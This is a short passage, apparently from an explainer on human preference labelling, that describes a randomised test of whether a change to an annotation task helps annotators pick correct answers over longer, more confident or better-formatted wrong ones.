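To test a change directly, a developer could randomly assign annotators to the old or the new version of the task and give both groups answers with known errors. The developer would then compare how often each group chose the correct answer in pairs where the wrong answer was longer, more confident or better formatted. In the example above, a change that increased the 18 correct choices without reducing the 48 would bring the labels closer to accuracy, even if it made them harder for a reward model to predict.
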